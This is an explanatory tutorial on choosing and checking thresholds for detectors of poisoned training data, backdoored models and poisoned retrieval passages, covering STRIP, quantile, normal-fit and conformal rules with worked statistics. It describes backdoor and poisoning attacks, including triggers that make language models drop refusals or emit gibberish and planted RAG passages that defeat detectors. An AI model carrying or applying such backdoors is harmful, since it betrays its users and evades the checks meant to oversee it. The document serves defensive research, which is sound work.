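# Setting and evaluating thresholds for detecting poisoned data and backdoored models

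## What does a poisoning detector do, and why does it need a threshold?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters some of the examples a machine-learning model trains on, or adds new ones, to change how the finished model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on working systems followed. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails that tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

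A poisoning detector is a program that searches for such tampering. It gives each case a detection score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks. If the score is above a fixed value, the threshold, the detector flags the case as poisoned. Without a threshold, a detector can only rank cases from most to least suspicious, which is not enough to decide which examples to delete or which inputs to refuse.

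### Backdoors and triggers

Much of the work on detection concerns backdoors, which are behaviours planted in training that appear only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, give a simple example using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and relabelled all 600 as sevens. The network trained on this data classified clean digits correctly 98.86% of the time, against 98.62% for a network trained without the poison. When the square was added, it answered 7 in 99.86% of cases, whatever the digit was. Testing accuracy on clean digits alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

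Language models are open to the same kind of attack, and it can take few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

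The relabelled digits illustrate a corrupted-label attack, which many papers call dirty-label, because the picture shows a 3 and the label says 7. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot control the labels, so they put the trigger on examples that already belong to the target class, such as genuine sevens. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, point out that this removes the mismatch an inspector could notice but requires the attacker to corrupt more of the dataset. The restriction is realistic in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software supplies the label. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against dirty-label attacks. Most published detection rates are therefore for dirty-label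 attacks, which are easier to detect.

### What a detector can examine, and what its errors cost

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they work on the training dataset, the trained model, or a single input to a model in use. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a fourth level, the retrieved context. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model together with the user's question. An attacker can plant passages in the collection. Researchers call this poisoning too, though in a looser sense, since no training takes place.

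At every level, the detector can flag a clean case (a false alarm) or let a poisoned one through (a miss). These two errors have quite different consequences.

**Training examples.** A false alarm here discards a clean example, and a miss leaves a poisoned one in the training set. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) treats a false alarm as a minor harm and a miss as a serious one, and *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) accepts extra false alarms for the same reason. Souly and colleagues' finding supports this ranking, because a small number of remaining poisoned examples can be enough to poison a model. *SCR* (2026), a recent detector for image datasets, catches at least 98% of poisoned images in every setting tested and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of clean ones on average. That is a strong result, but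 a text filter with a 98% catch rate would still leave 250 poisoned documents in place if the attacker had planted 12,500.

Some detectors filter the inputs to a deployed model. *IBD-PSC* (2024) compares this kind of filter to a network firewall. A false alarm rejects a legitimate input, and false alarms recur for as long as the system runs. On clean models, the IBD-PSC filter rejected under 3% of the clean images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but around 6% in GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. A car that failed to read one sign in seventeen would be impractical. A miss lets the attacker control the model's output. For example, if black-rimmed glasses trigger a backdoor in a face-recognition system, anyone wearing them passes as a person with higher privileges.

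**Retrieved context.** How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. Some defences delete only the suspicious passages. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes a suspicious cluster of passages before the model answers. Against one standard attack, it removed 95–100% of the poisoned passages and 3–10% of the clean ones, depending on the dataset. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tolerates an average false positive rate of 0.24 on clean retrievals, on the grounds that losing a few honest passages rarely changes the answer, while keeping a planted one may. A false alarm does more harm if a flag means the system gives no answer at all, as with the detectors tested in *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026). The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also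 raises one alarm for a whole retrieved set. At a balanced setting, it flagged about 13% of clean sets. Honest passages that agree can look coordinated, and the rate rose to 39% on 17 clean sets chosen because several passages supported the same correct answer.

When a detector judges whole models, a miss puts a backdoored model into service. A false alarm usually leads to a clean model being discarded or repaired, and repair can damage it. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested its detector on 48 clean models and got false alarms on 41.7% of those trained on ten-class datasets and 8.3% of those trained on datasets with many classes. Two existing repair methods lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20–31 points on average. Clean models are also hard to collect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models, but had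 only one such model for the Qwen family. In another of its tests, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5–6% above the threshold. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed the error.

### From a score to a decision: STRIP

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the form that most detectors of poisoned inputs share. A function $s$, which takes most of the design effort, turns the input $x$ into a score, and the detector flags $x$ when $s(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau$.

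STRIP, the 2019 method of Gao and colleagues, is an early example that is easy to follow. Newer detectors catch attacks that it misses, but Abad and colleagues found it to be the second most common baseline in the papers they reviewed. It relies on the fact that a trigger works on any image, which is also what makes the trigger useful to an attacker. Overlaying a clean 8 on a clean 3 produces an image that the network has trouble classifying. If the 8 has the square in its corner, the network still classifies the combined image as a 7.

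The computation runs as follows. STRIP draws $N$ clean images from a held-out set (100 in the main tests) and blends each of them with the incoming image. The network then processes every blend and returns a probability $y_i$ for each of the $M$ classes. For blend number $n$ the entropy of these probabilities is

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i .$$

The entropy is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class, and about 3.32 when it spreads it evenly over ten. STRIP averages over the blends,

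$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n ,$$

and flags the input if $H$ is at or below a boundary. Low entropy is the suspicious direction here, so the detection score is $s(x) = -H$, which rises with suspicion.

Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as a measure of how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend, but the formula measures how unsure the network is about each individual blend. If a network predicted a different class for every blend, each with full confidence, $H$ would still be zero. The method works on clean digits because blending tends to make the network unsure as well as change its prediction.

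The position of the boundary determines how many clean inputs are flagged and how many poisoned ones get through. With the square trigger on MNIST, clean digits had a mean entropy of 0.196. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the clean entropies and set the boundary at 0.026 to flag 1% of clean digits, which let through 1.85% of the poisoned ones. Raising it to 0.058 increased false alarms to 3% and cut misses to 0.75%. The paper's abstract gives an overall miss rate below 1% at the 1% setting, but the rate for the square trigger is higher. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest of any poisoned image was below 0.00000001, so any boundary between them separated the two perfectly, though only someone who had poisoned images could know that the gap was there.

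### Counting the outcomes

Take poisoned as the positive class, so that "positive" means "flagged". The MNIST test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned digits. At the 1% setting the reported rates correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,963 (true positives) | 37 (false negatives, or misses) | 2,000 |
| Clean | 20 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,980 (true negatives) | 2,000 |

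The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection power, is the share of poisoned cases that the detector flags, here 1,963 / 2,000, or 98.15%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 20 / 2,000, or 1%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean cases that it does not flag, which is always 1 minus FPR, here 99%. Each threshold gives one pair of FPR and TPR, called its operating point, and a ROC curve plots these pairs for all thresholds.

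Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so none of them depends on how common poisoning is. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are poisoned, combines counts from different rows, so it does depend on this. In this test it is 1,963 / 1,983, or 99%. If only one input in a thousand were poisoned and TPR and FPR stayed the same, the detector would flag about 982 poisoned inputs and 9,990 clean ones out of a million, and precision would drop to 9%.

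The distinction matters when reading the literature because papers use the same names for different metrics. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) defines its "false positive rate" as clean cases flagged divided by all cases flagged, which is 1 minus precision. On the MNIST counts this is 1%, the same as the ordinary FPR, but it rises to 91% when one input in a thousand is poisoned. *MDTD* (2023) defines TPR and FPR in the usual way but computes its "F1 score" from TPR and TNR instead of the standard precision and recall.

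"False acceptance" and "false rejection" are more confusing. The terms are familiar from biometrics, where a system admits a person or turns them away. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), on recognising people by their typing, treats the genuine user as the positive class, so the false acceptance rate equals the FPR. In STRIP, a false acceptance is a poisoned input that gets through. If poisoned is the positive class, that is a false negative, so a reader who equates false acceptance with a false positive will swap the two errors. Usage also varies within biometrics. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) lists "false positive rate" as another name for the false rejection rate.

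Papers also differ on whether high or low scores are suspicious. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) treats low scores as suspicious and reports "match" and "non-match" errors. Xian and colleagues describe their score as the chance that an input is clean, although their rule flags inputs with high scores. It is safest to identify a rate by what its denominator counts rather than by its name.

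| Source | Its term | With poisoned as the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | False rejection rate | FPR |
| Gao and colleagues | False acceptance rate | 1 − TPR |
| *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* | False non-match rate | FPR |
| *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* | False match rate | 1 − TPR |
| Jiao and colleagues | Clean filtering rate | FPR |
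| Jiao and colleagues | Poisoned document filtering rate | TPR |
| *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* | False positive rate | 1 − precision |

### The half of the table that the defender cannot fill in

A defender with trusted clean cases can run the detector on them and choose a threshold that flags about 1% of them. This sets the false positive rate (FPR), which can be guaranteed. Measuring the true positive rate (TPR) requires scores from poisoned cases, but the attack may not exist yet, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Xian and colleagues state formally that nothing can be proved about the detector's power, or TPR, unless the defender assumes something about the distribution of backdoored inputs.

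Gao and colleagues encountered this with a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image. They trained a CIFAR-10 network in which the trigger caused images from seven of the ten classes to be labeled "horse" but mostly failed on ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and poisoned images still differed visibly. They concluded that a defender with some poisoned images could have used the difference, but they assume the defender has none, and they left such triggers as an open problem.

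A threshold set on clean data can also work against one version of an attack and fail against another. Dahal and Xiong set thresholds for several retrieval detectors on 500 clean queries, at a nominal FPR of 1%. Two of the detectors measure the spread of the passages' retrieval scores. On the question set HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, each of these two stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five planted passages per question and the same thresholds, neither stopped any of the 96 such answers. A single planted passage stands out from the clean passages around it, but when planted passages fill the context, few clean ones remain for contrast.

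## How can a threshold be set using only clean data?

A defender who has only clean cases can set the false positive rate (FPR) but has to accept whatever true positive rate (TPR) results. Detectors use different methods to compute a threshold from clean scores, and a poor method can produce many times more false alarms than the defender planned for.

### The quantile rule

The simplest rule assumes nothing about how the clean scores are distributed.

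1. Run the detector on a clean calibration set of $n$ cases and record the scores.
2. Choose a target true negative rate (TNR), $1-\alpha$. A target of 95% means $\alpha = 0.05$.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)n \rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With 100 cases and a 95% target, $\tau$ is the 95th score, and five calibration cases lie above it.
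4. Freeze $\tau$ before looking at any test results.
5. Run the detector on clean cases that played no part in the earlier steps, and count the share that scores above $\tau$.

Step 5 matters because the threshold was chosen to make the calibration cases meet the target. If the defender changes the threshold because of the result in Step 5, the data used for that check become calibration data, and the defender needs new cases to check the new threshold.

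In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to BEAT, a filter for language models with a backdoor that switches off their refusal of harmful requests. BEAT joins each incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, samples the opening words of ten answers, and scores how far they differ from the usual refusals. The model still refuses when the incoming prompt is ordinary, but tends to stop refusing when it contains a trigger. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from half of the benign prompts, about 100, and checked it on the other half. The poisoned prompts came from two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

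| Model | Harmful requests | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AdvBench | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MaliciousInstruct | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | AdvBench | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | MaliciousInstruct | 99% | 7% |

The Llama results match the target. On Mistral, the filter raised two or three more false alarms per hundred prompts than planned, but with so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

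Many detectors also have parts that must be fitted to clean data, and the threshold should be set using different clean cases. The detector in *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) monitors AI agents that operate apps by reading screenshots and choosing where to tap. One component measures how far the agent's internal state is from the average clean state. The internal state has 2,048 dimensions, more than the number of clean steps used to estimate the average and spread, so all of those steps have the same measured distance. A threshold based on them would be meaningless. Kou and colleagues therefore divide their clean data, app by app, into separate parts for fitting, calibration and testing. They aimed for an FPR of 1% and measured 0.6–0.8% on the test part.

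Tied scores can make the rule fail. Suppose the target FPR is 1%, but 3% of clean cases share the highest possible score. The threshold then equals that score, so no case can exceed it and the detector never flags anything. Checking only clean data would not reveal the failure, because the FPR would be zero, which is within the target. If ties counted as flags, the detector would flag all 3% of those clean cases, exceeding the target. Ties left the detector unable to flag anything when Kou and colleagues adapted SCALE-UP, an image detector that checks how consistently a predicted label survives as pixel values are scaled up.

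### The normal-fit rule

Another common rule assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution. The defender estimates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and sets the threshold at $\mu + z\sigma$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the desired share of a normal curve. STRIP uses such a fit to set the boundary described earlier.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, use it to filter training data. They train a "mimic model" to imitate a model trained on clean data, and its output tends to be lower for poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10 the outputs for the calibration data had a mean of −0.5726 and a standard deviation of 0.2109. With $z = -1.96$ the boundary is

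$$-0.5726 - 1.96 \times 0.2109 \approx -0.9859 ,$$

and De-Pois flags anything below it. With the sign reversed, so that high scores are suspicious, the mean is 0.5726 and the threshold 0.9859. The same calculation gave boundaries of −0.073 and 0.683 on two other datasets, so the number cannot be carried from one dataset to another.

Chen and colleagues describe −1.96 as a 5% significance level, which is correct for a two-sided test. De-Pois flags only low outputs, so −1.96 cuts off 2.5%. A one-sided 5% test would use −1.645 and put the boundary at about −0.92. The calibration data were also 20% trusted images and 80% synthetic ones, so the fit describes real clean images only as well as the synthetic images resemble them.

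Fitting a curve to clean data makes it possible to set a threshold with few cases. Only about one clean case in a thousand lies beyond the 99.9% quantile, so estimating that quantile directly takes at least about a thousand cases, while a curve can be fitted using the mean and standard deviation of fifty. But the resulting threshold depends on the far tail of the curve, and fifty cases provide almost no evidence about the tail's shape.

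When clean scores are skewed, a threshold from a normal fit can flag several times more clean cases than intended. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most are near zero and a few are much higher. The standard deviation is also 1, and the share of clean cases above a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t}$. To keep 99% of clean cases below the threshold, the normal fit sets it at $1 + 2.326 = 3.326$. The share above it is $e^{-3.326}$, or 3.6%, instead of 1%.

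| Target TNR | Normal-fit threshold | TNR it achieves | Threshold that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.645 | 92.9% | 2.996 |
| 99% | 3.326 | 96.4% | 4.605 |
| 99.865% (three standard deviations) | 4.000 | 98.2% | 6.608 |

Stricter targets are missed by a larger factor. At 95% there are 1.4 times as many false alarms as planned, and at three standard deviations there are nearly 14 times as many. If the long tail runs toward low scores instead, the error reverses. When the same distribution is flipped, the 95% fit puts the threshold above the highest possible clean score. There are then no false alarms, but the defender may miss poisoned cases that a lower threshold would have caught.

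Real detectors exceed their target false-alarm rates by similar margins. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the attention heads of image models, which are parallel components that each weigh different parts of a picture. One score measures how much the heads concentrate on the same region, and another measures how unevenly focused they are. Each score's threshold is three standard deviations above its mean on 128 clean images, which should keep false alarms below 0.15%. Across four attack settings, the measured false-alarm rates were 0.17%, 1.58%, 3.00% and 5.94%. With 64 photographs of food as the calibration set, the rate reached 20.33% in one setting.

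Skew is only one possible cause of the excess false positives. The calibration images came from different datasets than the test images, which probably explains part of the excess. Using two scores also adds to it, because the detector flags an image if either score is too high. In the 5.94% setting, the two scores separately flagged 4.22% and 1.76% of clean images, which add up to almost exactly the combined rate. But two rates of 0.15% would add up to only 0.3%, so using two scores does not explain most of the excess. Huang and colleagues report that clean scores are approximately normal, but a sample of 128 images will usually contain no scores from the top 0.15%, so it cannot confirm that the approximation holds where the threshold is set. Kou and colleagues avoid adding two false positive rates by calibrating a single combined score, so their 1% target applies to the final decision.

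A defender who expects the detection statistic to be skewed can fit a skewed distribution to it. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) uses a Gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to test whole models for backdoors. For every ordered pair of classes, the method searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the model mistake most images of one class for the other. If there is a backdoor, an unusually small change is enough. The statistic for each pair is 1 divided by the size of the change, so a large value is suspicious.

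A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs, and the detector uses the most suspicious one. If each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the pairs were independent, 99% of clean models would have at least one false alarm. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the largest of the 90 values would be at least as high as the one observed, $1 - G(r_{\max})^{90}$, where $G(r)$ is the fitted probability of a value up to $r$. They flag the model if this probability is below 0.05, which should give false alarms on 5% of clean models. To be flagged, a model must have a pair in the top 0.057% of the fitted distribution. The correction is sound if the pairs are independent, but it relies heavily on the Gamma curve being accurate in its far tail.

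### The extreme-score rule

Some detectors set the threshold at the most suspicious score in the clean calibration set. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector compares an image with detailed descriptions of each class and with descriptions that have irrelevant sentences attached. A clean image matches the two kinds of text to quite different degrees, but an image with a trigger matches them about equally. A small difference is therefore suspicious, and the threshold is the smallest difference found in the clean validation set.

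When the threshold is the most extreme score among $n$ clean calibration cases, the defender doesn't choose a target FPR, but $n$ implies one. If a new clean case comes from the same source and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it is the most extreme is $1/(n+1)$. The expected FPR is 1% with 99 clean images and 0.1% with 999. Collecting more clean data therefore makes the detector flag fewer cases, whether or not the defender wants that. A single unusual clean image can also move the threshold a long way.

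The rule suits cases where poisoned and clean scores are far apart. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* applies it to whole models, and every backdoored GPT-2 model scored at least 1.96 times the threshold. On Qwen, the lowest backdoored score was 1.34 times the threshold. However, that threshold was set from a single clean model ($n = 1$). By the formula, the next clean model has even odds of exceeding it, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about the FPR. Niu and colleagues mention that a defender could instead choose the threshold to limit missed attacks, but that requires examples of the attack.

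### One threshold per class

A single threshold controls the FPR averaged over all classes, but the FPR can differ widely between classes. Suppose ten equally common classes share a threshold with an FPR of 5%. If all the false alarms fall on one class, the detector rejects half of the clean samples in that class and none in the others.

Pooling can also help an attacker. Inputs with a trigger usually all end up in the attacker's target class. If clean members of that class have low scores while other classes have high ones, a pooled threshold can miss poisoned inputs whose scores are unusually high for the target class. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by giving each predicted class its own detector and threshold, set for an FPR of 5% with 200 clean images per class. The detector follows an image through the layers of a network and records how close it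 stays to clean examples of the class the network finally predicts. A poisoned image often starts near its true class and moves toward the target class.

The paper writes this threshold as the $\alpha$-quantile of the clean scores, with $\alpha = 0.05$. An implementation needs the $1-\alpha$ quantile, because the $\alpha$-quantile would flag 95% of clean images. The method uses the same images to fit the detector and set the threshold, so their scores may be lower than those of new clean images. The effect seems small in practice, since the precision and F1 scores that Mo and colleagues report for two attacks on two datasets imply false positive rates of about 4–6%, close to the intended 5%.

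Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more clean data. The method needs 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Each threshold still depends on only the ten highest scores in its class, so it is less stable than a single threshold based on all 8,600 images.

### What a flag means when poisoning is rare

Precision falls when poisoning is rare, as the MNIST example showed, and how much it falls depends on the chosen TNR. If 100 examples in a training set of 100,000 are poisoned, a detector with a TPR of 90% flags 90 of them. At a TNR of 95%, it also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean examples, which is 4,995. Precision is then $90 / 5{,}085$, or 1.8%.

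| TNR | Clean examples flagged | Poisoned examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table keeps the TPR at 90% to isolate the effect of the TNR. With a real detector, raising the threshold also lets more poisoned examples through. In general, with a poisoning rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}} .$$

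For half the flags to be correct, the FPR must be about $\pi \cdot \text{TPR}$, which is 0.09% here. Because the defender does not know $\pi$, they cannot calculate precision in advance, but they can calculate how it would change under different assumptions.

Published precision figures often come from test sets where poisoning is common. Mo and colleagues report precision of at least 94% against the same two attacks, using 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images per test. For one attack on CIFAR-10, their figures imply a TPR of about 93% and an FPR of about 6%. A detector with those rates would have a precision of 1.5% on the training set above.

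### Choosing the target

If the defender knew every quantity involved, the best threshold would minimise the expected cost of both errors,

$$(1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}\cdot c_{\text{false alarm}} + \pi\cdot(1-\text{TPR})\cdot c_{\text{miss}} ,$$

where each $c$ is the cost of one error. Clean data reveal only the FPR. A defender who also has examples of attacks can do more. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), for example, trains both clean and poisoned models and picks the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR. This gives the two rates equal weight, however rare poisoning is, and the resulting threshold is tuned to the attacks in the collection.

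Without attack examples, the practical starting point is the number of false alarms a team can review. A team that can review 200 a day from a million clean inputs needs a false positive rate of at most 0.02%. The calibration set must be large enough to estimate a rate that low.

Lowering the target FPR can also lower the TPR, and a defender with only clean data can't measure by how much. When Kou and colleagues lowered their target FPR from 1% to 0.5%, the average TPR over five kinds of attack fell from 97.2% to 84.4%, and the worst fell from 89.8% to 56.9%. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports similar trade-offs for detectors of poisoned training labels, with thresholds set on 1,000 trusted examples. In an attack involving dogs and cats, lowering the target from 5% to 2% cut one detector's TPR from 81.9% to 38.8%. In an attack involving trucks and deer, the same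 change cut another detector's TPR only from 99.3% to 98.5%.

The target TNR should therefore depend on what happens to a flagged case. When the defender deletes flagged training examples, a TNR of 95% may be acceptable. In the example above, the training set shrinks from 100,000 to 94,915 and the number of poisoned examples falls from 100 to 10. The clean examples are lost only once, before anyone uses the model, and a large dataset usually has many similar examples to replace them. The low precision hardly matters, because nobody has to inspect the flagged examples. If people did inspect them, they would read 5,085 examples to find 90 poisoned ones, compared with 1,089 examples at a TNR of 99%.

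Deleting flagged examples does more harm when those examples have something in common. In the tests of IDEA, every false alarm fell among the roughly 5% of clean steps that looked least typical, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those. A training filter that behaves this way could remove most of a rare category while removing only 5% of the clean data overall. Setting a separate threshold for each class limits the damage if the rare category is its own class.

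If a service receives a million legitimate queries a day, a filter that wrongly refuses 5% of them would turn away 50,000. Almost every refusal would be a mistake if triggers are rare. Someone who sends 20 legitimate queries would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. The errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose requests are unusual, however. Mo and colleagues call a false positive rate of 5% acceptable in practical applications, but that is hard to defend for a filter that blocks inputs to a system in use.

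A threshold with a high FPR can still be useful at this stage if a flag leads to something milder than refusal. IDEA first applies a quick test with a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceed. Any step that exceeds it goes through a slower check, which takes about 0.8 seconds, and only a step that fails the combined test goes to a human operator. The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm there adds only a short delay, whereas a false alarm at the final threshold, set at 1%, interrupts someone's work.

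## How many clean samples are needed, and what do they guarantee?

A threshold chosen from clean scores can have a proven limit on its false positive rate (FPR), but not on its true positive rate (TPR). The number of clean cases needed depends on whether the limit must hold on average across calibration sets or for the one calibration set the defender has. Guaranteeing an average FPR of at most 1% requires at least 99 clean cases. Being 95% sure that a particular threshold has an FPR of at most 1% requires at least 299, and one published theorem for backdoor detectors requires more than 18,000.

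### The conformal argument

Suppose a defender has the scores of $n$ clean calibration cases, and a new clean case arrives. The $n+1$ cases are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, which is true when they are independent draws from the same source. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new case's rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$, which is why the extreme-score rule has a rate of $1/(n+1)$. This holds for any score distribution, including skewed ones that a normal distribution fits poorly.

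Methods built on this argument are called conformal. For a target FPR of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. With $n = 100$ and a 5% target, $0.95 \times 101 = 95.95$, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score. A new clean case exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five of all 101 scores, which has probability 5/101, or 4.95%. The plain quantile rule uses the 95th smallest score, which raises the probability to 6/101, or 5.94%.

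With fewer clean samples, moving the threshold by one rank changes the expected FPR more. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a detector for language models that fill in masked words in parallel. It uses 50 clean prompts and sets the threshold at the third-highest score for a target FPR of 5%. The expected FPR is 3/51, or 5.9%, and the measured FPR on unpoisoned models was 5.2–7.6%. The conformal rule would have set the threshold at the second-highest score, with an expected FPR of 3.9%.

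The rule also requires at least 19 clean cases for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, the required rank is above $n$, and no calibration score is high enough. Kou and colleagues reached this limit when they reduced the clean data for IDEA, their detector for agents that operate apps. They used only about half of their calibration steps to set the final threshold, so 100 steps left about 50, and the lowest FPR they could guarantee was 1/51, or about 2%.

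The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each input. With high scores suspicious, the formula that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$. If three of 100 clean cases score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 4/101, or 4%, and a 5% target flags it. This does not mean that the input has a 4% chance of being clean. That chance depends on how common poisoning is, which the formula leaves out.

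### The average and the individual case

The 4.95% in the example is an average over many defenders, each with their own 100 clean cases. One defender's calibration cases may happen to score low, which sets the threshold too low for as long as the detector runs. Bates and colleagues point out that an average guarantee may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set.

If the clean cases are independent draws and there are no ties, the true FPR of a threshold at rank $k$ of $n$ scores follows a Beta distribution across defenders, with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$. For the 96th of 100 scores, this is Beta(5, 96), which has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. About 44% of defenders have a true FPR above 5%, and about 9% have one above 8%.

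| Clean calibration cases | Average FPR | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 2.0–8.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.00% | 0.7 points | 3.9–6.2% |
| 10,000 | 5.00% | 0.2 points | 4.6–5.4% |

The variance is close to $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many clean cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows in a simulation that the average guarantee describes a single predictor well with 1,000 calibration cases but not with 100.

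Some published bounds do not make this distinction clear. *RPP* (2026), which describes a detector of poisoned training examples, states an FPR limit of $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$ for a given calibration set. The ranking argument supports that limit only for the average FPR across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a higher FPR.

Measuring the FPR adds a second source of randomness. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the calibration sample determines the true rate, and the test sample determines how far the observed rate differs from it. Kou and colleagues redrew both samples 20 times for their 1% threshold. The pooled FPR met the target, but the worst draw had seven false alarms in 298 clean steps, or 2.3%. With about 300 steps for calibration and 300 for testing, the ranking argument gives a 9% chance of seven or more false alarms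 in any one draw, so one such result in 20 draws is unsurprising. The same random variation could explain BEAT's 5–8%.

These calculations assume that clean cases are independent. But steps in the same app resemble one another, so 300 steps contain less information than 300 independent ones. When Kou and colleagues resampled whole apps to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval for the FPR extended above 1% for three of the five attacks.

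### A guarantee for one threshold

A defender who wants to be confident about a particular threshold can set it higher. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show how much higher in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They first simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the observed FPR within 5%. Only about half of the thresholds chosen this way, across 1,000 simulated datasets, had a true FPR below 5%.

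Their remedy follows from a short argument. Let $t$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all clean cases exceed. A threshold has a true FPR above $\alpha$ only if it lies below $t$. For the $k$-th smallest calibration score to lie below $t$, at most $n-k$ of the $n$ scores can lie above $t$, and each does so with probability $\alpha$. The chance of a bad threshold is therefore a binomial probability,

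$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^{i} (1-\alpha)^{n-i} .$$

The defender chooses an acceptable chance of failure, $\delta$, and takes the lowest rank $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$.

The safest available threshold is the highest clean score, $k = n$, which fails with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For a 1% target and 95% confidence, $0.99^n$ must be at most 0.05, so $n$ must be at least 299. For a 5% target, 59 clean cases are enough. The team in the previous section could review 200 alarms from a million clean inputs, so it needed an FPR of 0.02%, which requires 14,978 clean cases at the same confidence.

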